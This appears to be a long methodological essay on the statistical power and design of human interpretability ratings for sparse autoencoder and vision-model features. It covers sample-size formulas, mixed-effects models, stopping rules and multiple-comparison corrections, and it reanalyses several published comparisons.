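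Researchers can check their planned analysis before they collect data. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, suggest simulating a study thousands of times to estimate its power. If the simulation assumes that the two methods being compared are equal, the share of significant results estimates the false-positive rate.

### Analysing raters and features together

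A test on feature averages ignores the method-by-rater variation. If three raters judge every feature and all three happen to do better with method A, all of A's averages rise together, so the spread among them doesn't reflect the shift. Psychologists often responded to Clark by running one test across people and another across items, and accepting a result if both were significant. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that this is not strict enough, because each test leaves out the variation that the other covers.

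Clark's own solution combines the two test statistics, F₁ for people and F₂ for items:

min F′ = F₁·F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 9 and F₂ is 5, both tests will usually be significant, since the threshold is about 4. But min F′ is only 3.2, which is not significant. Min F′ can be too conservative when people or items vary little.

Mixed-effects models handle both sources of variation at once and have largely replaced such combinations. "Fixed effects" in these models are the quantities that researchers want to know, such as the gap between methods. "Random effects" are deviations that belong to the particular features and raters in the sample. The model estimates how widely these deviations vary and includes that variation in the uncertainty of the gap. For right or wrong answers, a suitable model is

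log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁·M + feature + rater + preference·M

where p is the probability of a correct answer and M is 1 for method A and 0 for method B. β₁ is the difference between the methods, "feature" is how easy a feature is, "rater" is a person's general ability, and "preference" is that person's individual advantage with method A. In the widely used R package lme4, researchers would write the right-hand side as method + (1 | feature) + (1 + method | rater).

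Eshima and colleagues used a model of this kind to test whether topics become easier to interpret when researchers supply keywords in advance. Crowdworkers saw four sets of four words, three from one topic and one from another, and picked the set that didn't belong. Each worker answered five questions about the keyword model, five about a standard model and one easy attention check. The basic version of the keyword model received 545 answers per task, but only about 25 per topic.

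Their analysis included an intercept for each worker, representing general ability, and an intercept for each topic, representing difficulty. It also included a slope for each topic, so the keyword model's advantage could be large for one topic and small or negative for another. Because 25 answers give little information about a single topic, the analysis pulled uncertain estimates towards the average of all topics. The basic keyword model did better than its standard counterpart on coherence and on a task that also showed a topic label. Another version, for texts that change over time, showed no clear advantage on court opinions.

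A slope for each topic makes sense here because the same topic, such as "law and crime", appears in both models. Most SAE features belong to only one method, so an analysis can't test whether method A improves a particular feature of method B.

Every worker judged both models, but the analysis had no slope for each worker, so it assumed that the keyword model helps all workers equally on the log-odds scale. Barr and colleagues warn that leaving out such slopes can greatly increase false positives. The omission probably did little harm here, because 545 answers at ten per worker come from about 55 workers, whose individual preferences would mostly average out. It would be more serious with five raters who each judge a hundred features.

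Models with many random effects sometimes fail to produce an estimate, especially with little data. Barr and colleagues suggest simplifying them without dropping the slopes, for example by assuming that a rater's general ability and preference are uncorrelated. They advise against removing a random effect just because it isn't significant, since small studies often miss real variation.

### Matching features

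Researchers can also reduce the error that comes from the choice of features before collecting any answers. If features from early layers of a network are easier to understand than those from late layers, a sample that contains more early-layer features for A than for B will favour A. Drawing the same number of features from each layer for A and B prevents this. Researchers can also control for firing rate, the share of inputs that activate a feature, by pairing each of A's features with one of B's that fires about as often.

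If the true scores of paired features have a correlation of r, the feature part becomes 2σ²(feature)(1 − r)/F. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error in the example would fall from 7.0 to 5.9 points. To benefit from this, researchers must analyse the difference within each pair, because an ordinary t-test for two separate groups does not account for the matching and would give a standard error that is too large.

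When the methods under comparison write descriptions of features instead of finding them, both can describe the same 50 features, which gives the closest possible match. Differences in how coherent the features are then cancel out, but the advantage of one method can vary from feature to feature. That variation may be much smaller, though researchers still need enough features to measure it.

Matching on firing rate can also hide a real difference between methods. Suppose rare features are harder to understand, and method A finds many of them while method B finds few. A matched sample would contain mostly common features from both methods, so A might look as good as B, even though someone picking features at random from A's dictionary would more often find a confusing one. Researchers can use the matched comparison to learn whether A's features are more coherent than B's at the same firing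 rate, but they need random draws from both dictionaries to learn which is easier to read as a whole. Matching on layer doesn't have this drawback if the researchers chose the layers themselves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for example, trained both of their methods at the same 27 places, so they could compare the methods within each place.

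## How many features and judgments a comparison needs

Researchers can calculate how many features they need before recruiting raters. They need to choose the smallest difference between methods they want to detect, and estimate how much features and individual answers vary. For a typical intruder test with one judgment per feature, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 360 features per method, and detecting 5 points takes more than 1,400.

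### The sample-size formula

If there are enough raters for their individual preferences to average out, the variance formula for F features per method and J judgments per feature gives a standard error of

SE = √(2 × [σ²(feature) + σ²(residual)/J] / F)

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. When the true difference is Δ, measured gaps scatter around Δ, and 80% of them lie above Δ − 0.84 × SE. The study has 80% power if this point falls exactly on the threshold:

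Δ − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE, so Δ = 2.80 × SE

Inserting the standard error and solving for F gives

F = 15.7 × [σ²(feature) + σ²(residual)/J] / Δ²

The factor 15.7 is twice the square of 2.80. For 90% power it rises to 21, so the study needs a third more features. Researchers who can't change the number of features can solve for Δ instead. This gives the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that the study would detect 80% of the time.

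When each answer is either right or wrong, the between-feature variance and the residual variance add up to p(1 − p), where p is the method's mean accuracy. Humans averaged 65% in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, which gives a total of 0.2275. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the between-feature variance is 0.09 and the residual variance is 0.1375.

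| Judgments per feature | Features per method, 10-point difference | Judgments per method | Features per method, 5-point difference | Judgments per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 357 | 357 | 1,429 | 1,429 |
| 2 | 249 | 498 | 997 | 1,994 |
| 5 | 184 | 920 | 738 | 3,690 |
| 20 | 152 | 3,040 | 608 | 12,160 |

Even with unlimited judgments per feature, detecting a 10-point difference would require 141 features per method. A 2-point difference, which could easily be the gap between two similar SAE designs, requires 25 times as many features as a 10-point difference, or about 8,900 per method with one judgment per feature.

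The formula relies on a normal approximation, which works well for hundreds of features. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns against this approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, so researchers who plan a small study should check the result by simulation. *evalci* offers a formula for comparing language models, and a simulation for cases where two models tend to fail on the same items.

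### More features or more judgments

Collecting 20 judgments per feature instead of one cuts the number of features needed by more than half but multiplies the total number of judgments by eight and a half. Hoyle and colleagues paid $3 for an intruder survey of about 40 questions, or 7.5 cents per judgment. At that price, detecting a 10-point difference would cost about $54 with one judgment per feature and $456 with 20. Text snippets take longer to read than single words, so the real costs would be higher, but the ratio would stay the same.

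One judgment per feature is always the most efficient choice if judgments are the only cost. With a fixed budget of B judgments per method, F equals B/J, and the variance of the gap becomes

2 × [J × σ²(feature) + σ²(residual)] / B

This grows with J, because every extra judgment about an old feature takes the place of a new feature.

A design with one judgment per feature is also easier to plan, because researchers don't need to know the between-feature variance. The next table shows how many features per method are needed to detect a 10-point difference when mean accuracy is 65%.

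| Standard deviation of features' true scores | 1 judgment each | 5 judgments each | 20 judgments each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 357 | 84 | 33 |
| 23 points (rough estimate for Paulo and Belrose's features) | 357 | 138 | 97 |
| 30 points | 357 | 184 | 152 |
| 40 points | 357 | 272 | 256 |

In a test with five options, the standard deviation of accuracy across features can be at most about 40 points if no feature scores below the guessing level. If a researcher expects 10 points and collects 20 judgments about each of 33 features, but the true standard deviation is much larger, 33 features will be far too few. With one judgment per feature, the number of features needed depends on the mean accuracy and not on the standard deviation. The number is highest at a mean of 50%, where detecting a 10-point difference takes 393 features.

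Extra judgments are worth paying for in some studies. Features can be expensive, for example if an AI agent has to run many experiments to write an explanation of each one. If adding a feature costs c times as much as adding a judgment, the cheapest design has

J = √(c × σ²(residual) / σ²(feature))

With the variances from the first table, this gives about one judgment per feature if c is 1, four if c is 10 and nine if c is 50. Once a study has used every feature in a small dictionary, only extra judgments can add precision.

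Careless raters are another reason to collect more judgments per feature. Suppose 20% of all answers are random guesses among five options, which shrinks a 10-point difference to 8 points. The number of features required rises from 357 to 604 with one judgment each, but only from 152 to 165 with 20. The design with one judgment per feature still needs the fewest judgments in total. But when features are also costly, carelessness raises the best number of judgments per feature, from about four to six if c is 10.

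Some researchers want to score individual features, perhaps to decide which ones to use. One answer per feature is not enough for this, because it gives a score of either 0% or 100%. With 20 answers, the measured score of a feature whose true score is 65% has a standard error of 11 points. To plan how to score descriptions of single neurons, *Beyond Top Activations* compared showing more inputs for each neuron with asking more raters about each input. At most budgets, the error was smallest with more inputs and only one or two raters for each, depending on how it combined their answers. It chose two raters for each of 90 inputs, at about 70 cents per description.

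The sample-size formula leaves out raters' individual preferences for one method, which add uncertainty that more features cannot reduce. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 3.6 points. If raters' individual advantages with a method have a standard deviation of 5 points, a study with one judgment per feature needs about 424 features with 25 raters, or 588 with ten, instead of 357. For a 5-point difference, 25 raters would need 2.7 times as many features as the table shows. Ten raters could not reach 80% power with any number of features, because their preferences alone would make the standard error too large.

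### Raters or topics: the simulation by Hoyle and colleagues

Hoyle and colleagues used a simulation to decide how many raters to recruit for their comparison of topic models. In each run, each of model A's 50 topics was equally likely to be coherent or incoherent, and model B had four fewer coherent topics than A. Simulated raters found the intruder 85% of the time in coherent topics, a rough estimate from Chang and colleagues' data, and one time in six in incoherent ones. The simulation pooled all answers about each model and ran a one-sided test at the 5% level. They wanted enough raters for A to score significantly higher in 90% of runs.

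They simulated the rating task in a similar way, with three levels of coherence. They moved four topics from the top level to the bottom, which lowered the average rating by 0.12 points on a three-point scale. They set the noise in the ratings so that simulated raters agreed with each other about as well as real raters had in an earlier study.

The paper's main text gives a minimum of fifteen raters per topic for both tasks, but according to the appendix, the simulation showed that the rating task needed fifteen and the intruder test needed 25. Under the same assumptions, fifteen raters would give the intruder test a power of only about 74%. The real study seems to have followed the appendix, because the intruder scores it lists for individual topics, such as 0.65, 0.77 and 0.96, all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 26, while the ratings fit fifteen raters.

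In this simulation, Model B always had exactly four fewer coherent topics, so chance in the choice of topics could not hide or exaggerate the difference. Treating topics as fixed in this way suits a comparison of two particular topic models, but not a comparison based on a sample of SAE features.

The true difference in the simulation is 4/50 × (0.85 − 0.17), or 5.5 points. Suppose half of method A's features and 42% of method B's are coherent, and researchers draw 50 features from each at random. The average between-feature variance is about 0.115, so the choice of features alone produces a standard error of

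√(2 × 0.115 / 50) = 0.068

or 6.8 points. The difference is therefore only 0.8 standard errors, however many raters answer. Even with unlimited raters, a one-sided test would find it only about 20% of the time.

Researchers would need about 630 features per method with 25 judgments each, or about 1,300 with one judgment each, to detect a difference of 5.5 points with 80% power in a two-sided test. The first design takes almost 16,000 judgments per method, about 12 times as many as the second. A researcher who applies the rule of 15 or 25 raters to a sample of 50 SAE features would collect many judgments and still have little chance of detecting the difference.

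### Why other simulations favour different designs

Card and colleagues recommended larger studies and, in particular, more raters per item, which seems to conflict with the advice to collect one judgment per feature. They examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 language-processing conference, in which people rated the output of a new system and a baseline. In 69% of the comparisons, raters judged 100 items or fewer, and in 57% each item received three ratings. Card and colleagues then simulated such studies, using estimates from several large datasets of how much items and raters vary. With typical variation, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80% power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the low-variance simulations, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items still took ten or more ratings per item.

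In their studies, both systems respond to the same inputs, so much of the variation between items cancels out. Adding items therefore helps less than it would in a comparison of two dictionaries, where each feature belongs to only one method.

The surveyed studies also used very few raters, most commonly three. Three was also the most common number of ratings per item, so in many studies the same three people probably rated everything. If raters' individual advantages with a system have a standard deviation of 5 points, three raters add 4.1 points to the standard error, and the minimum detectable difference can't fall below about 11 points no matter how many items they rate. More ratings per item help in such a study because they bring in more people. In a feature study, researchers can get the same benefit by dividing the features among many raters, without collecting a second judgment about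 any feature.

Card and colleagues also warn that studies with low power exaggerate the differences they find. The made-up study with 100 features per method and a true difference of 10 points reaches significance only if the measured difference exceeds 13 points. Its significant results would average about 17.5 points, so readers who saw only those results would think the advantage was 75% larger than it is.

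For the same reason, researchers shouldn't calculate power from the difference they have just measured, which Card and colleagues call a trap. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which introduces an automatic score for whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, uses a script by Card and colleagues and reports a power of 0.33 for the comparison of its two best scores. Reporting a low figure openly is good, but if the calculation used the measured difference, as the description suggests, the figure adds no information beyond the p-value. Researchers should choose the difference in advance, based on what size matters to them or what earlier studies found.

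In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can be the best use of a fixed budget. They simulated two models that predict how people rate texts, for example for toxicity. One model's answers followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's were distorted. When they measured each model's average distance from the mean human rating, more ratings per item helped most. With 1,000 items, at least 25 ratings per item were necessary for a significant result. When they only counted which model came closer on each item, adding items helped more.

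The distance measure benefits from more ratings per item because noise in the human average shrinks the measured difference between the models. Suppose one model is exactly right about every item and the other is always off by 5 points, while individual raters have a standard deviation of 20 points. With four raters per item, the human average is typically off by 10 points, so both models appear to make large errors, and their average distances differ by only about 1 point. With 100 raters, the difference grows to 3.4 points and the noise around it also falls.

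In a comparison of average coherence, however, random errors in single answers cancel out over many features, and the expected gap is the same for any number of judgments. The advice from Homan and colleagues applies more directly to studies that use human scores of individual features as a standard, such as a test of which automatic score comes closer to the human scores. Even in those studies, the number of ratings needed depends heavily on the measure. In one set-up in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, 1,000 ratings were enough to detect a difference in average distance, but a difference in precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are correct) required 50,000. Homan and colleagues also treated every rating as independent, although in practice the same person usually rates many items.

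Evidence from real ratings supports using one judgment per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators. Three translators rated each document, so Riley and colleagues could draw many smaller studies from the data and check how often two of them agreed. They counted a pair as stable if every significant difference in the first study went in the same direction in the second. For a fixed number of ratings, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings each for half as many documents.

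Riley and colleagues also found that the English–German studies were about twice as stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document as when the versions went to translators at random. Researchers who compare two descriptions of the same feature can similarly give both to the same rater. The study covers only translation and uses experts who know the task well, so the best number of ratings could be higher for untrained crowdworkers. But it tested the trade-off on real disagreements between people, whereas Homan and colleagues had to assume how ratings of a single item vary.

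### Deciding when to stop

A sample-size calculation protects against false positives only if researchers stick to the planned size. If they check the p-value as answers come in and stop at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false positive. With two equally good methods and a 5% threshold, checking after each of five equal batches produces a false positive about 14% of the time, and ten batches raise that to 19%. Researchers who keep collecting answers and checking indefinitely will eventually get a significant result.

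In *vONTSS*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared their topic model with three others, using ten topics from each and raters from Mechanical Turk. They write that they chose enough crowdworkers to bring the p-value between the best and second-best methods below 0.05, which meant at least 18 workers per topic. Their model came first in both tasks. Workers found 40% of its intruders, compared with 29% for the next model (p = 0.014), and gave it an average rating of 2.51 out of 3, compared with 2.42 (p = 0.036).

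Xu and colleagues may have meant a power calculation done beforehand. But taken literally, the sentence describes a rule that guarantees a significant result, so the p-values would be no evidence that the difference is real.

Adding raters instead of topics makes such a rule more dangerous. Suppose two models are equally good and their topics' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten randomly drawn topics each, the models will differ by 6 points or more half the time because of which topics the researchers drew. If the test treats all answers as independent, about 50 raters per topic are enough to make a 6-point gap significant. A researcher who keeps adding raters will therefore usually conclude quite soon that one model is better.

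The simplest protection is to fix the number of features, judgments and raters in advance and publish the plan. Researchers who want to be able to stop early can use a stricter significance threshold at each check. With one check halfway and one at the end, a threshold of 2.9% at both keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. They should add new features at each stage, with the same number of judgments for each, and analyse each feature's average rather than individual answers.

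Researchers can estimate the variances in the sample-size formula from a pilot study or take them from earlier work. Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) provide reference calculations for this purpose, using data from 371 participants, in *OpenHEXAI*, a set of tools for studying how explanations affect people's decisions with AI. They caution that the numbers don't carry over directly to a new experiment. Estimates of the between-feature variance from a small pilot can also be far off, which is another advantage of collecting one judgment per feature.

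### Comparing several methods

Most papers compare more than two methods, and each additional pair is another chance for a false positive. Three methods form three pairs, and five form ten. If all the methods were equally good, ten independent tests at the 5% significance level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The rate is somewhat lower when tests share a method.

The number of tests grows further with every dataset and task. Hoyle and colleagues compared three models on two datasets with two tasks, which makes 12 pairwise comparisons. They also ran a one-sided test at the 5% level in each direction, so each comparison between equally good models had a 10% chance of a significant result.

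The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The stricter threshold requires a larger observed difference, so the comparison also needs more features. With one judgment per feature, detecting a 10-point difference takes 357 features per method for one pair of methods, 476 for three pairs and 606 for ten.

Holm's procedure gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, calling results significant until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, rather than the chance of having at least one. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its rank from the smallest, and calls that result and all those with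 smaller p-values significant.

| p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.017 | Yes | 0.017 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | No | 0.033 | Yes |
| 0.040 | Not tested | No | 0.050 | Yes |

Holm's procedure is the better choice for a paper that names one method as the best, because a single false positive could make that claim wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits a broad survey in which a few errors do little harm. *evalci* can apply either procedure and always includes all pairs of models, so users can't reduce the correction by leaving out comparisons they don't want to report.

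Researchers can also limit the number of tests when they plan the study. If they only want to know whether a new method beats four existing ones, they need four tests rather than ten. Another option is to start with an overall test of whether the methods differ, such as the analysis of variance that Ma and colleagues use for their power calculations. A significant result doesn't identify the better method, so researchers still need pairwise comparisons, usually with a correction for multiple testing.

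### Showing that two methods are equally good

Some researchers want to show that a method requiring fewer resources produces features just as coherent as those of a more demanding one. A non-significant difference isn't enough to show this, especially in a small study. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces an SAE that needs fewer learned values and compares two versions of it with a standard SAE. Two language models rated 25 features from each SAE on a five-point scale. The paper calls the larger version "statistically indistinguishable" from the standard SAE.

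If features' average ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the minimum detectable difference with 25 features per method is about 0.8 points on the five-point scale, so the comparison would probably have missed a real loss of half a point. In the same paper, the judges named a concept for all 25 features of the standard SAE but for only 21 of the 25 features of the most compressed version, and even that difference is not significant on its own (p = 0.11).

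To show equivalence, researchers can use the same two one-sided tests as for experts and lay raters. If the methods really are equal, the number of features for 80% power is

F = 17.1 × [σ²(feature) + σ²(residual)/J] / margin²

For a standard deviation of 1 point and a margin of half a point, this comes to about 70 features per method, nearly three times as many as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used. An intruder test with 65% accuracy and one judgment per feature needs about 1,560 features per method for a margin of 5 percentage points, and about 9,700 for a margin of 2 percentage points.

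A non-inferiority test needs fewer features because it only has to show that the cheaper method isn't worse by more than the margin. The factor falls from 17.1 to 12.4, so a 5-point margin requires about 1,130 features if the methods are equal. If the cheaper method is 2 points worse, only 3 points remain between the true difference and the margin, so the test needs about 3,100 features. Researchers who expect a small loss should include it in their calculation.

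The meaning of a non-inferiority result depends on the margin. Hoyle and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to find out how often automatic scores indicate a winner that human scores don't support. The smallest margins their study could test with 90% power were 0.05 for the intruder test and 0.11 for ratings. They describe both as roughly equal to 2.5 incoherent topics. But with the success rates in their simulation, replacing one coherent topic out of 50 with an incoherent one lowers the intruder score by 0.014, so each margin corresponds to almost four topics when the same calculation is done for ratings. This is nearly the same difference that they had designed the study to detect.

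Setting the margin this way also gives studies with fewer raters or topics a wider margin, which makes it easier to call a clearly worse model "not inferior". A better basis for the margin is what users would notice or how much coherence they would give up for a method that needs fewer resources. If the study can't include enough features for that margin, the researchers should report the confidence interval for the difference and leave the question of equivalence open.

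## What published comparisons could have detected

Readers can also apply the sample-size formula to a finished study. The minimum detectable difference is again 2.80 standard errors for a two-sided test and 2.49 for a one-sided test. If a paper reports only a confidence interval for the difference, the standard error is the interval's full width divided by 3.92 (for a 95% interval) or 3.29 (for a 90% interval). This calculation doesn't use the measured difference, so it avoids the problem that Card and colleagues warn about.

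### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and baseline SAEs in pairs. Each of the five raters for Pythia-2.8B judged one Gated and one baseline feature at each of 15 places in the network, for a total of 150 features. The seven raters for Gemma-7B did the same at 12 places, and one rater covered all 12 twice, which adds another 192 features. This gives 171 pairs. In each pair, the same person judged both features, and both came from the same model, layer and type of place.

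The measured advantage of 0.13 points for Gated features, with a one-sided p-value of .060, has a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. The rest follows from the interval:

Standard error = 0.26 / 3.29 = 0.079

Minimum detectable difference = 2.49 × 0.079 = 0.20

Pairs needed to detect 0.13 = 171 × (0.20 / 0.13)² ≈ 390 (before rounding)

If the true advantage were 0.13, a study of this size would detect it only half the time. An advantage of 0.13 equals the effect of changing 13 of every 100 labels from "no" to "maybe", a difference some users might care about.

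The data support Rajamanoharan and colleagues' cautious conclusion that Gated features are at least comparable. Because the interval starts at 0, a non-inferiority test would succeed even with a margin of 0.05 points. The abstract's phrase "similarly interpretable" has less support, since the true advantage could be as large as 0.26 points.

Results may also differ between places in the network, which the average would not show. The study used 57 pairs from each of three places: the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens; the outputs of MLP layers, which process each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both kinds of layer add.

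| Place | Advantage of Gated features | 90% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | .003 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | .47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | .59 |

The MLP result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. But with 57 pairs the minimum detectable difference is 0.34, so a significant result at a single place probably exaggerates the true advantage. A direct test gave weak evidence that the advantage differs between places (p = .047). A follow-up would need only about 105 new pairs from MLP outputs to detect an advantage of 0.25.

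The baseline dictionaries in the paper's benchmarks had 50% more features, to make up for the extra computation that Gated SAEs need in training. If larger dictionaries contain more specialised features that are harder to read, part of the 0.13 advantage may come from dictionary size. The advantage also seems to have varied between raters in the Pythia data, where a test for such variation gave a p-value of .05, though the same test gave .76 in the Gemma data. If the advantage had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across raters, the standard error with twelve raters would rise from 0.079 to about 0.098, and the minimum detectable difference would rise to 0.24.

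### JumpReLU SAEs

*Jumping Ahead* used nearly the same procedure to compare three architectures. Besides Gated SAEs, it tested JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. The researchers picked 27 SAEs of each type, covering three layers, three kinds of site in the network and three levels of sparsity. Each of five raters judged one feature from every SAE, for a total of 405 features, or 135 per architecture.

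The paper's evidence that the architectures are similarly interpretable is that the shares of "yes", "maybe" and "no" look alike, with a 95% interval drawn around each share. It reports no test of the differences between architectures. Suppose that raters answer "yes" for about 60% of features. Each share then has a margin of about 8 percentage points, and the gap between two architectures has a standard error of

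√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 135) = 0.060

The minimum detectable difference is therefore 17 percentage points for one pair of architectures, and 19 points with a Bonferroni correction for all three pairs. If raters would accept 65% of one architecture's features and 55% of another's, the study would miss this difference about 60% of the time.

Analysing the data in pairs, as the Gated SAE study did, might help a little. If the differences within pairs vary as much as they did in that study, the minimum detectable difference is about 0.25 on the 0–2 scale. An advantage of 0.13, which is what the study measured for Gated over baseline SAEs, would reach significance in fewer than a third of such studies.

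*Jumping Ahead* therefore provides good evidence against a large loss of interpretability. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the better reconstruction of JumpReLU SAEs "does not come at the cost of interpretability". A non-inferiority test would need about 1,200 features per architecture to rule out a loss of more than 5 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers, assuming the architectures are equal. The study has an advantage over most others in that its features come from 27 dictionaries per architecture, so an unusually good or bad training run would have little effect on the averages.

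A second experiment in the paper used a much larger sample, about 154,000 features. The researchers had a language model, Gemini Flash, explain 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs and then predict their activations from the explanations. They found a small but notable improvement from Gated to JumpReLU SAEs. These scores may not track human judgment, but a difference that small could easily go undetected in a sample of 405 features.

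Random sampling also left out the features most likely to cause problems. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these features tend to be less interpretable. They make up fewer than 0.06% of a dictionary, so a random sample of 135 features has less than a 10% chance of including one. However, 0.06% of a dictionary with 131,000 features is almost 80 features, and if each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, about eight or more will be active on a typical token. Someone who reads through the features active on a sentence would see them repeatedly, although they have almost no weight in the rating study.

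### The large comparison of vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest human comparison of this kind, and one of the few with a published power analysis. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, they asked whether larger models and larger training sets make the individual units of image networks easier to understand. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). They drew 84 units at random from each model, and 30 Mechanical Turk workers answered a two-alternative question about each unit. The reference images included nine that activated the unit strongly and nine that did so weakly.

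Zimmermann and colleagues planned the sample with a pilot study, in which they and other lab members answered questions about two models. The models differed by 10 percentage points, and the units' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. They decided that a difference of 10 points would matter in practice. With a 1% significance threshold, which allowed for five tests, and 95% power, they needed 86 units per model. They chose 84 to get a whole number of participants.

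Nine models form 36 pairs, so the threshold for the smallest p-value under Holm's procedure is 0.14% rather than 1%. The table shows what the design could detect, assuming 80% average accuracy and the standard deviation from the pilot. The second row keeps the total at 2,520 responses per model but collects one response for each of 2,520 units.

| Design for each model | Minimum detectable difference, one pair | Strictest threshold for 36 pairs |
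|---|---|---|
| 84 units, 30 responses each | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| 2,520 units, 1 response each | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |

Even under the strictest threshold, the study had almost 90% power to detect the 10-point difference it was designed for. Using more units with fewer responses each would have halved the minimum detectable difference. But Zimmermann and colleagues also wanted reliable scores for individual units, so that other researchers could use them to develop automatic measures. Adding units also takes a lot of computing time when the reference images are synthetic, since one step in generating a unit's images took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card.

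With natural reference images, workers scored around 80% for all nine models, and most pairwise differences were not significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that there were no practically relevant differences. This conclusion is justified because they had stated how large a difference they considered relevant and had enough units to detect it. Their data cannot rule out that scale improves scores by 3 or 4 percentage points.

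Despite the many responses, the evidence for the conclusion about scale in general is limited. Only two pairs of models isolate the effect of training data. In each pair, one model was trained on 1 million images and the other, with the same architecture, was pre-trained on 400 million. Models of different sizes also had different architectures, and the largest was small by current standards. The scores also depend on the choice of test images. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme images with slightly less extreme ones for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to 50%.

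A later paper, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), argues that workers can sometimes answer correctly without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the two new images also shows corn, a worker can pick the other image. The paper describes a control experiment that tests this by replacing the strongly activating references with images that reveal almost nothing about the feature. If the task measured only understanding, workers should then score 50%.

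Such shortcuts would shrink the measured differences between models, as random guesses do. If workers can solve 30% of the questions by elimination for every model, the 9.3-point difference in the table corresponds to a difference of about 13 points on the questions that require understanding.

Researchers may have to discard much of the crowdsourced data they collect. In this study, Zimmermann and colleagues rejected 57,310 of 133,310 responses, or 43%. They rejected 10,570 only because the worker had already taken part. The other rejected responses, 35% of the total, failed at least one other check. One check required workers to get at least four of five catch trials right, which about 19% of people would do by guessing. The researchers paid everyone, so each usable response cost 1.75 times as much as each collected one, and the total came to about $12,000.

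### Expander SAEs

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* compared a standard SAE with two versions that limit how many of the 512 activation values in the network's layer each feature direction can use. The limit is 200 in one version and 7 in the other. The table gives the language models' average ratings of 25 features per SAE.

| SAE | Average rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.59 | 0.19 |
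| Expander, 200 values per feature | 3.72 | 0.19 |
| Expander, 7 values per feature | 2.83 | 0.22 |

The paper calls the 200-value version "statistically indistinguishable" from the standard SAE. The standard error of their difference is √(0.19² + 0.19²), or 0.27, so the minimum detectable difference is 0.75 points, slightly below the rough estimate of 0.8. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the 200-value version could be clearly worse or clearly better than the standard SAE.

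The study could reliably detect only losses of about 0.75 points or more, which is roughly the loss caused by the most extreme compression. That 7-value version has 73 times fewer learned values in its decoder than the standard SAE, and its rating was 0.76 points lower, a difference that the study did detect. According to the appendix, the loss for the 200-value version "falls below the measurement noise floor", which is accurate, but the noise floor is high.

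The judges saw features from only one training run per architecture, although the paper used three to test reconstruction. Drawing features from all three would have required no extra training.

### Recent comparisons with human raters

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 recruited a reasonable number of people but asked them about very few items. In a preference study from *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), 23 participants saw eight images, each with two concept-based explanations, and said which they preferred, giving 184 answers. If the answers were independent, simple choices, the share preferring one method would have a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and the study could detect a method that people prefer about 60% of the time.

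However, preferences probably depend on the image. If the share of people preferring one method varies between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error with eight images is 9.4 points. About 80% of people would then have to prefer the better method for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and adding participants would barely lower that percentage.

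*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested only two features, one for leafless branches and one for water, in a study that began with 21 participants. The researchers limited the number of features because even two took people 25 minutes on average. The study can show whether people understand these two features, but it can't support a claim about the whole dictionary. If people scored 70% on one feature and 80% on the other, the standard error of the average would be 5 points, and a 95% interval based on two values would extend 12.7 standard errors, or 64 points, in each direction. The researchers also selected the two features from those with the highest activations, so even a precise average would not describe a typical feature.

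*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the opposite problem. It compared three ways of generating images that show what a feature responds to, on the same 100 randomly chosen SAE features. Four people and two language models rated the images from 1 to 4 without knowing which method had produced them. The people and both models gave the highest scores to the paper's own method, EnergyDPS.

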